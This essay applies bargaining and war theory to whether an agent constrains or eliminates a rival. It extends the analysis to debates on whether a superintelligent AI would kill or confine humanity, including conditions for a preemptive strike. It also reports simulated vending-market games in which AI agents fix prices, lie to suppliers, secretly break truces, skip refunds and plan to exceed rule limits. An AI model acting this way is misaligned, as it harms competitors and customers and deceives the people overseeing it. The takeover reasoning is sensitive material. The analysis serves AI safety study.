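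### What the agent loses when the rival leaves

The other firm may rent depot space from the agent or carry some of its parcels to the suburbs. The agent can also learn from it. If the firm tries evening deliveries in one district, the agent finds out whether customers there will pay for them and doesn't have to run its own trial.

If the rent, transport and information the rival provides are worth more than 418 to the agent, the agent is better off keeping the rival open. This no longer holds once the agent can get them elsewhere for little more. A harsh constraint can also destroy the value it was meant to preserve. A firm that has shrunk by two-thirds needs less depot space and has less money to spend on experiments.

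The rival's departure may also make room for a stronger competitor. Suppose a newcomer with a unit cost of 10 might take the rival's place. The agent's profit would then return to 900, after it had spent 450 on forcing the rival out. With overheads of 100 and *k* at 1, elimination is the worse choice if the chance of the newcomer entering is above about 37 per cent.

But a badly weakened rival does little to keep newcomers away. If the agent left the rival alone, a newcomer would earn about 506 sharing the market with both companies. If the agent had raised the rival's unit cost by 25.7, the newcomer would earn about 837, nearly as much as the 900 it would earn with the rival gone. An agent that wants its rival to deter newcomers therefore has to leave it fairly strong. The threat of a newcomer gives the agent no reason to hold back if entry is difficult, or if the constraint would also affect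 the newcomer, as booking every charger in the city would. Krattenmaker and Salop consider exclusive contracts unlikely to work against competitors in markets that have many companies and are easy to enter.

### When the agent may be mistaken

An agent can be wrong about whether a rival is an obstacle. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that the other firm takes its customers. If it is right, eliminating the firm would add €10,000 a month to the agent's profit, and constraining the firm would add €7,000. But there is a 20 per cent chance that shops send parcels only because of the firm's cheap service. In that case, eliminating the firm would cost the agent €30,000 a month, and constraining it would cost €10,000 a month until the agent lifted the constraint.

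If the agent eliminates the firm immediately, its expected gain over a year is €24,000. If the agent instead constrains the firm, learns after a month whether its view was right, and lifts the constraint if it was wrong, its expected gain is €65,200. Immediate elimination would be the best plan only if the agent were more than 99 per cent sure of its view.

However, the constraint is attractive here because it gives the agent a chance to learn, and that chance is temporary. An agent that finds after a month that it was right would gain more by then eliminating the firm, which brings the expected gain for the year to €91,600. Uncertainty may delay elimination without preventing it. It also offers no protection if the agent is overconfident, or if the harm from a mistake would appear only after years.

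Being able to reverse a constraint can also make it a weaker threat. Salop and Scheffman point out that a company can often make increases in a rival's costs irreversible, which makes its threats more credible. If the other firm knows that the agent can cancel its charger bookings at any time, it may decide to wait until the agent does.

### Whether a powerful AI would kill people or confine them

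Researchers who think an AI might one day take control from humanity have debated a similar choice, whether it would kill people or leave them alive with little power. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares concludes that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them.

One of his reasons is that the AI would use the biosphere for fuel if that yielded more energy than it took to extract, as in the "cheap lunch" theorems he wrote with Benson-Tilsen. Even an AI that left living things alone might freeze them by surrounding the sun with solar collectors.

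The AI would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than setting up surveillance they could never evade. He also doesn't expect people's usefulness to save them, because the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and a capable enough AI could turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on this. Christiano thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a probability closer to 50 per cent than 99. But he guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He said that keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce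 the danger from people to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources.

As with the delivery agent, let *g* be what the AI gains by killing people instead of confining them, and *v* the value it places on their survival, both as shares of everything it could ever have. It kills them if *g* is greater than *v*. Soares sets *v* at zero, so any gain is enough. If Christiano is right that *g* is at most a billionth, an AI that valued human survival at two billionths would leave people alive. If it disliked people just as slightly, it would kill them.

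Christiano thought it quite plausible that an AI would have some concern for people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies spend far more than that on wildlife, or on honouring gods they don't believe in. He added that people might bargain for their lives by promising to run simulations of AIs that believed they had won, and to reward the AIs that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people.

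Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about humans at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that preference by replacing people with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing them. He gave a low probability to the outcome closest to constraint, in which humanity survives but is confined to the solar system with primitive technology. Another participant answered that an AI could be more generous, and that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the human body needs. Killing may still be easier than guarding, as Soares claimed, but the difference may be too small to determine which an AI would choose.

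The estimate of *g* changes if several AIs are fighting one another. Christiano thought such fighting was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start adds almost nothing to the AIs' combined resources, but it might raise one AI's share from 50 to 60 per cent. That gain of 10 percentage points is 100 million times as large as a billionth, so a faint concern for people would no longer protect them. Soares expected one AI to pull ahead too quickly for long fights over resources.

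Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, first gave a rough estimate of a 50 per cent chance that an AI with unintended goals would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over. He later revised this to about 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that it would kill more than half. Another commenter thought that sparing people would be a much greater burden on an AI than most of the participants assumed, and that billions would probably die even if it cared about them a little. These are personal guesses about a situation that nobody has observed.

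Christiano's argument also implies that a weaker AI could have more reason to kill people than a very powerful one. A very powerful AI could guard people using a negligible share of its resources, but one that had only just gained the upper hand might be unable to contain them, or might need to carry out its threats to make them back down.

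## When eliminating a rival pays better

The delivery agent may leave the other firm in business because of a fine, lost rent or the threat of a newcomer. These reasons matter less if the other firm is growing, because the agent may be able to beat it this year but not next year. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states, where it can lead one side to attack even though both would prefer a settlement.

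### Why fighting is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. He imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each person. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69.

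More generally, suppose one side would win a fight over something worth 1 with probability *p*. If fighting costs that side *a* and the other side *b*, both prefer any peaceful division that gives the first side a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but the range is always as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting. So a good chance of winning doesn't by itself explain a fight, because the stronger side could have used it to get a good deal without fighting. The result assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes gambling for its own sake.

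### What can prevent a settlement

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If both people in the $100 example are sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both of them that much. Neither has much reason to believe what the other says about their own strength, because each gains by exaggerating it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't change their minds by praising its own forces, and that explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

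In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) doubts that private information explains every war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's abilities well, yet many such wars continue. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Better information can therefore make a fight more likely if it reveals that no acceptable offer would satisfy the opponent.

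Some stakes also seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes couldn't share. Fearon thinks the sides in such disputes could usually compromise through payments or by taking turns. Powell goes further and denies that indivisible stakes are a separate cause of war. If a fight would give one side the throne with a probability of 0.7, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances without the damage. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

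This is a commitment problem. The two sides fail to settle because at least one can't credibly promise to keep an agreement it could gain by breaking. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Expecting to meet again doesn't make them safer, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

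### A rival that is getting stronger

A commitment problem can also arise because one side will be stronger later. Suppose the other delivery firm expects a large investment next year. The city's parcel market is worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. The agent could start a price war that lasts until one firm closes and the other gets the whole market. Its probability of winning would be 0.8 if it started now, but only 0.5 after the investment. The price war costs each firm 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Fearon or Powell.

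Fighting now is worth 7.8 to the agent (0.8 × 10 − 0.2) and 1.8 to the rival (0.2 × 10 − 0.2). Together they would get 9.6 out of a possible 10, so both would prefer a settlement that gave the agent 8 and the rival 2.

But the rival can't credibly promise to accept 2. After the investment, it could expect 0.5 × 9 − 0.2, or 4.3, from fighting over the later years, so it could insist on at least that much despite its promise. Even if the rival gave up the whole market this year, the agent would get at most 1 + (9 − 4.3), or 5.7. The agent therefore does better by fighting now.

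Fearon points out that a declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. The agent can therefore have reason to fight now even if neither firm misunderstands the other and it doesn't expect the rival to start a price war later. If the agent could commit to fighting next year rather than giving up more of the market, the rival would gain less from growing, and the agent would have less reason to fight now. But such a threat is hard to believe, because by then the agent would do better by giving in.

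Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, what the rival can get by fighting rises from 1.8 to 4.3, a shift of 2.5, while the surplus is only 10 − 7.8 − 1.8 = 0.4.

Powell shows that the same condition explains why an advantage to striking first is dangerous. A side that keeps talking gives the other the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Conceding a disputed object can also shift power if the object is itself a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. According to Powell, such concessions lead to war only if one of them shifts power sharply enough. If each shifts it only slightly, the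 two sides can keep adjusting their agreement.

History gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one that a country fights to stop a rival from growing stronger. But Fearon himself thinks that Germany's fear of Russian growth made it more willing to risk war in 1914 but was not enough to cause the war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so we can use them to recognise a dangerous situation but not to predict that a fight will follow.

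### When holding the rival back is enough

The agent may also be able to stop the rival from getting the investment. The agent's chance of winning would then stay at 0.8, and fighting would still be worth only 1.8 to the rival, so a settlement could give the agent as much as 10 − 1.8, or 8.2.

| What the agent does | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 7.8 |
| Lets the rival grow and settles later | At most 5.7 |
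| Holds the rival at its present strength and settles | At most 8.2, minus the cost of the constraint |

Constraining the rival is better for the agent than eliminating it if the constraint costs the agent less than 0.4. That limit assumes the agent gets everything the two firms save by not fighting. If they share the savings equally, the agent gets 8, and the constraint must cost less than 0.2.

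The constraint needn't stop all of the rival's growth. If the agent loses nothing by imposing it, settling is at least as good as fighting now as long as the agent's chance of winning later stays above about 73 per cent. But the agent needs to be confident that the constraint will work. If it gets 8.2 when the constraint holds and 5.7 when it fails, it should choose constraint only if the chance of success is above 84 per cent. If imposing the constraint also lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 in either case, the chance has to be above 92 per cent. An agent could accept a lower chance of success if it could spot a failing constraint and fight while it still had an 80 per cent chance of winning.

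The constraint must also last. Suppose the later period is nine years, each worth 1, and the agent loses 0.05 a year by blocking new investors. It loses 0.45 in total, so fighting now is better. Powell describes a similar reason for war, in which a state loses less by attacking an enemy once than by spending forever to deter it.

The rival may agree to the constraint. It would get 1.8 from a fight but could get as much as 2.2 from a settlement, so it has reason to decline the investment if the agent can verify that it did. Fearon notes that a rising state can likewise gain by limiting its own strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that won territory was expected to let its neighbours make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack.

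To pay better, elimination also has to last. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise existing explanations of war based on commitment problems for not explaining peace as well, a requirement set by the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In the delivery example, a price war solves the agent's problem only because the winner keeps the market for good. If closing the rival led the investor to fund an equally strong newcomer next year, fighting now would be worth about 4.4 to the agent, and it would do better to wait.

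### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He considers whether a leader would use one, and compares the leader's position with that of the United States after 1945. Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It might have been able to use them to stop other countries from building their own, but it didn't.

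Bostrom suggests several reasons why people might hold back from attacking a rival when an AI would not. Most people value extra resources less as they get richer, so they won't risk everything for a chance of much more. They may also follow moral rules that forbid an attack. Governments are often divided or unsure that a plan will work. An AI with an open-ended goal might lack these reasons for restraint, and might be better at judging its chances of success.

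However, a leader has little reason to attack if its lead is permanent. Suppose the agent is certain to win both now and later. The rival would only lose by fighting, so it would give in to any demand. The agent could take the full 10 without a fight, but would get only 9.8 if it fought. Tarsney's argument that nearly any goal favours near-absolute power gives the agent a reason to seek such a lead, but not to destroy everyone else once it has one.

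A lead is more dangerous when it will soon disappear. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best possible moment. So American leaders considered a preventive war, though they never began one.

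The American monopoly shows that a leader can let an advantage pass, but not whether it did so because of moral scruples or because it expected to lose too much by attacking. This is the main weakness of using the case to predict what an AI would do. If expected losses were the reason, an AI that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself might act differently. But it might also be able to hold them back with little loss, and then it wouldn't need to eliminate them.

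### People as makers of a competing superintelligence

An AI might see little direct danger from people if it were far more capable than they are. But it would still have the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for stopping people from building a second superintelligence. In the bargaining model, the arrival of an equally strong competitor is a large and sudden shift in power.

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that the AI wouldn't control the deadline. Another company might finish its system next month, so a young AI might have to act before it was ready. Suppose the AI in the delivery example instead had only a 30 per cent chance of winning now, and that this would fall to 10 per cent after people had built a competitor. Fighting now would be worth 2.8 to it and waiting at most 2.1, so it would start a fight that it would probably lose.

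Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with time to prepare to hide what it was doing until people could no longer interfere. Its goal would then be either to permanently remove people's ability to build competitors, or to become so strong that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it even slightly. They doubt that the second option is always possible, because some attacks may take a lot of resources to defend against no matter how strong the AI becomes.

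Bostrom had already given his pi-calculating agent a reason to eliminate threats, so Totschnig (2023) goes too far in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* by complaining that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. A competing superintelligence would be an especially serious threat to Bostrom's agent.

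The main objection is that an AI could stop people from building a rival superintelligence without killing them. Training a large AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so controlling the factories and data centres might be enough. If Christiano is right about how few resources it would take to contain people, a powerful AI might give up almost nothing by doing this. Soares's doubts about surveillance matter more for a weak AI, which might be unable to watch every laboratory, and a single failure could be enough for people to create a competitor.

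### Whether people and AI systems would go to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the common obstacles to a settlement would be unusually serious.

Each side would find it hard to judge its chances of winning. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well an AI would fight, and there have been no wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Many people might also assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools. They would then be certain of winning and see no point in bargaining.

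AI systems would also be getting stronger, which puts people in the position of the delivery agent. Goldstein expects systems to improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps to speed up the process by improving themselves. Some possible compromises would also change the balance of power, since an AI would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if people let it improve itself.

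His other concern is that a small war could turn into a war of elimination. He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can coordinate on familiar limits, such as sparing civilians and cities. But an AI may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

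Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities and limits on how fast those capabilities grow. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or a place in democratic institutions. The limit on growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, but as in the delivery example, it works only if it is reliable, and competing companies and governments would each have reason to break it. A separate AI territory could make the problem worse by giving AI systems somewhere to grow unobserved.

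The most serious objection is that if the limit on growth fails, the period in which people could still make a deal with AI systems might be short. Goldstein's analysis covers only that period. He leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, which he compares to people stepping on anthills, because they would lose so little by fighting that bargaining would no longer matter.

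### Making peace worth more through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to change what people and AIs each gain from peace. They start from current law, under which the company that made an AI owns it. If the AI shares only 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would have reason to resist, and people would then have more reason to shut it down. In their model, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

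Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Giving it a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more powerful. A contract in which each side promised never to destroy the other would also be useless, because if one side broke it, the other might not survive to sue.

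Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. Each deal would benefit both sides, and a side that destroyed the other could expect no more deals with it.

In the earlier example, people could be the side whose chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Without trade, they get 7.8 by attacking now and at most 5.7 by waiting. If the two sides share the gains from trade equally, peace is better for people only if trade adds more than 4.2 to a future worth 9. If their chance of winning would fall to 0.1 instead, trade has to add more than 11.4. The faster AI systems gain power, the more valuable trade has to be to prevent an attack.

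The main objection is that people might soon have nothing worth buying. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could stay useful even if AI systems were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth €1,000, and it could do a job in six minutes. If the AI did the job, it would use €100 worth of its time, so it would gain by paying a person €20 to do it instead, even if that person took all day.

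This protects people only if €20 is enough to live on and the AI has no cheaper alternative, such as building a simple machine to do the job or seizing the land and energy that the person uses. Trade could also speed up the shift in power, since an AI that owned property could spend its earnings on more computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen. They see these rights as a foundation for further laws that would place duties directly on AI systems, because an AI with property and contracts would have something to lose if it broke those laws.

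## What AI agents have done to competitors in simulated markets

The delivery agent is hypothetical, but real AI agents have run competing businesses in simulated markets. Researchers can read the agents' emails, notes and the reasoning they wrote before acting, which show what the agents did to competitors and sometimes what they expected to gain.

### The vending machine game

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test in which a single AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and is scored on the money it has at the end. It has to find and negotiate with suppliers, order stock, set prices, answer customers' complaints and pay a daily fee. Obstacles include late deliveries and suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The company built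 the test to find out whether an agent can keep making coherent decisions over a long period, its co-founder Petersson (2026) explains in *Vending-Bench*.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email one another and trade goods, and each tries to finish with the most money. In the July 2026 games, according to Inc. Russia, the machines stood side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents knew the other operators were AIs, but they saw only human names and couldn't tell which model they were writing to.

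An agent could also report a competitor to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says every report received the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon," and nobody ever intervened.

This market meets several of the conditions for constraining a rival. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a rival with lower prices takes the agent's sales. The agents can influence one another through email and trade, and they face no fines or lawsuits. The single-agent test has no competing machines, so we can't tell from its scores whether an agent gained by weakening a rival.

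### From price cartels to control of supply

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed in the Arena against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel by email. It recruited all three competitors to charge $2.50, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

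Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. When GPT-5.2 ran short of KitKats, Opus 4.6 raised its own KitKat price by 75 per cent, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

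Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, did much less of this. Andon Labs found no instances of it deceiving others or using supply to gain power of the kind seen in earlier models, but it still joined price-fixing and market-sharing deals. In one run, it noted that agents could report one another for unfair behaviour, decided that coordinating prices didn't break the rules, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened operators who undercut the agreed price. It told one group that a competitor called Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", because Opus 4.8 and its partner had larger reserves.

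Claude Fable 5, released in June, went back to trying to control a competitor's supplies. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate that competitor's prices. Fable 5 wrote that it saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan works the same way as the cheap depot space scheme in the delivery example.

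In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive, but with so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that the number of emails didn't fully explain the difference, because the share of emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

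### Broken truces

In the July games, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game, so it may have had more agreements to break. These counts don't measure how likely each model was to keep a promise.

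Inc. Russia describes how one agreement collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus 5 matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

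Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each operator sells 10 bottles and makes $6.50. An operator that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20. If the others match it the next day, each makes $6.40 from then on. Cheating gains the operator $12.70 once and loses it 10 cents a day afterwards, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. Cheating is much less profitable if the others respond with a price war.

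Economists have a simple condition for when cheating doesn't pay. Suppose *n* sellers share the profit equally, and the game has no known last round. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit for one round, but earns nothing afterwards if they respond by selling at cost. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction δ of the same profit today, keeping to the agreement pays when

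δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

δ has to be at least 0.67 with three sellers, as in the July games, and at least 0.75 with four, as in February, so larger cartels are harder to sustain. An operator in a one-year game also has good reason to cut its price on the last day, when nobody can retaliate.

Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't say so for a week, according to TechFeed. During that week, both of Kimi K3's competitors charged low prices.

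Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked. It offered competitors discounts if they charged retail prices that favored it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one.

### The games of September 2026

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a newer round of four Arena games, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

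All three still deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In one single-agent run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00. In another, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals too, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for.

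The three models may have treated competitors better than suppliers because they had learned to avoid cartels in particular. If so, their refusal to fix prices doesn't show that they would also refuse to send a rival to an expensive supplier.

### A wider experiment

At Harvard Business School, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung gave 20 models a similar task, both alone and in markets of four agents. They asked the agents to maximise a simulated vending business's profits for a year, without telling them to cut legal or ethical corners or forbidding it. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the researchers found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including unpaid refunds and collusion on prices. Soltes said the agents did this deliberately to increase profit.

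This supports the Arena results with evidence from a larger group of models. Only the collusion involves competitors, since an agent can withhold a refund even when it has no competitors.

### Constraint, collusion, deception and elimination

The agents' conduct falls into several groups, and some acts belong to more than one.

| Act | Models | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Offering wholesale discounts in return for control of a rival's prices | Opus 5 | Constraint |
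| Planning to make a rival dependent on its supplies | Fable 5 | Constraint |
| Sending rivals to expensive suppliers | Opus 4.6 | Constraint and deception |
| Fixing prices | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Collusion |
| Secretly abandoning a truce | Opus 5 | Deception |
| Inventing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers | Opus 4.6, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | Deception |
| Threatening a price war that a rival couldn't survive | Opus 4.8 | Threat of elimination |

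Sending rivals to expensive suppliers is the clearest case of constraint. The agent earns nothing from the advice itself, so the advice fails the no-economic-sense test. But it can be very profitable when customers buy from the cheapest machine. If two operators both pay $1.50 for a bottle, a price war can leave them both selling at $1.50 with no profit. If one of them has to pay $1.90, the other can charge $1.89, win every customer and make 39 cents a bottle.

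Raising the price of KitKats when a rival has run out passes the test, because Opus 4.6 could earn more from each KitKat without doing anything to the rival. Opus 5's wholesale business passes only in part. Selling stock to competitors can be profitable in itself, but refusing a discount to anyone who sets their own prices makes sense only if Opus 5 gains from controlling those prices.

A cartel is weak evidence that an agent will harm its competitors, because all the members may gain from it. The broken truces are stronger evidence, because the agent that cheats gains by harming the others.

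There is less evidence that agents have tried to drive a rival out of the market. Opus 4.8 threatened competitors with ruin to get them to restore their prices, and said that it didn't want a price war. If that was true, it was threatening to eliminate competitors in order to constrain them, as the bargaining model would predict when both sides have something to lose by fighting.

### Whether misconduct raised profits

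Some individual acts were clearly profitable. After Opus 5.5 falsely claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda, the new supplier matched that price, which saved the model 35 cents a can compared with its old price. It is much harder to show that models which behave badly make more money overall.

The latest two Arena rounds ended as follows:

| Round | Model | Final balance | Agreements with rivals |
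|---|---|---|---|
| July, six games | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | Broke 2 |
| | Opus 5 | About $7,000 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six games, broke 11 agreements |
| | Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | Broke 1 |
| September, four games | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Did not collude |
| | Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Did not collude |
| | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Did not collude |

The July balances come from TechFeed and the September averages from Andon Labs. We can't conclude from the higher balances in September that avoiding cartels is profitable, because the models and their opponents had changed since July.

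In July, Opus 5 broke the most agreements and came second. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. Ignoring complaints therefore saved Opus 5 about $108 a game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still finished about $400 behind.

Fable 5 proposed all the collusion in its five Arena games and came last. GPT-5.5 refused to take part and finished ahead of it. One possible reason is that a cartel helps any seller outside it. If two machines charge $2.50, a third can charge $2.40 and take their customers. Fable 5 may also have been worse at the rest of the job, since it made less money than Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine without competitors.

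GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show that a model can do well without lying. Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real, and that GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-agent score, $15,515. But these results don't show that honesty helped, since both models may have been skilful enough to do well despite being honest.

Comparisons between models can be misleading. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs gives several reasons for the lower earnings that are unrelated to ethics. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice as much and often left its machine mostly empty.

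A fairer test would run the same model against the same opponents many times, allowing it to collude or mislead rivals in some runs and preventing it in others. The difference in its final balance would show how much the misconduct was worth. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that agents sometimes constrain or deceive others because they expect to gain, and that some of these acts are profitable. There is no sign that a model needs to do this to win.

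### Reasoning or imitation

According to the instrumental argument, an agent will constrain a rival when it works out that this would help it reach its goal. But AI models learn from text that includes news reports of cartels, business advice and stories about ruthless tycoons. An agent might form a cartel because a competitive business owner in such a text would, without having worked out whether it would be profitable.

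Much of what the agents wrote looks like means-end reasoning. Fable 5 called a scheme "technically collusion, which is risky", but added that the payoff could be significant. Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save it money and effort, because there was no clear penalty. A model that was only playing a greedy shopkeeper would be unlikely to check first whether anyone would punish it.

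However, a model imitating business owners could produce similar sentences, since owners in books and films also explain their schemes. A model's written reasoning may also not show what led to its decision. Some of the conduct fits imitation better. Opus 4.8 charged far more for Coke than its competitors and kept the price high even when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". The phrase is common in marketing, but the plan was a poor one in a market where customers bought the cheapest drink.

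Training could also have made the behaviour a habit, so that a model misbehaves without working out in each game that it would benefit. Andon Labs suggests that models behave badly if their training environments reward it, and then find ways to justify it to themselves. Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a price agreement that it could present as "market stabilization".

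Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing what an act achieves while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. For example, if a shop next to the machines always sold water for $2, a cartel charging $2.50 would sell nothing. An agent that reasons about profit should notice this and stop proposing the cartel, while an agent that imitates business stories might continue because the emails and competitors would still resemble those in such stories.

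The same idea applies to constraining competitors. If each machine's customers never bought from another machine, an agent would gain nothing by sending a rival to an expensive supplier. An agent that did so anyway would be following a script or a habit, or would have some goal other than profit.

Researchers could also keep the payoffs the same but have agents choose numbers in an abstract game, with no mention of prices, companies or competitors. Agents that reason about payoffs should still find the profitable strategy, but agents that imitate business writing should find it less often because the game no longer resembles anything in that writing.

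The most likely explanation is that the agents get the idea of a cartel from their training text and use some reasoning to decide whether to try it. The balance between imitation and reasoning affects what we should expect in new situations. An agent that mainly imitates would mostly repeat methods that people have already written about. One that reasons well could find new ways to constrain a rival, and could also recognise when it would do better to leave the rival alone.

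### Whether the agents were just following orders

Vending-Bench tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A person who received that instruction might also think the usual rules no longer applied. The agents' misconduct is therefore poor evidence that AI systems spontaneously develop a wish to harm competitors.

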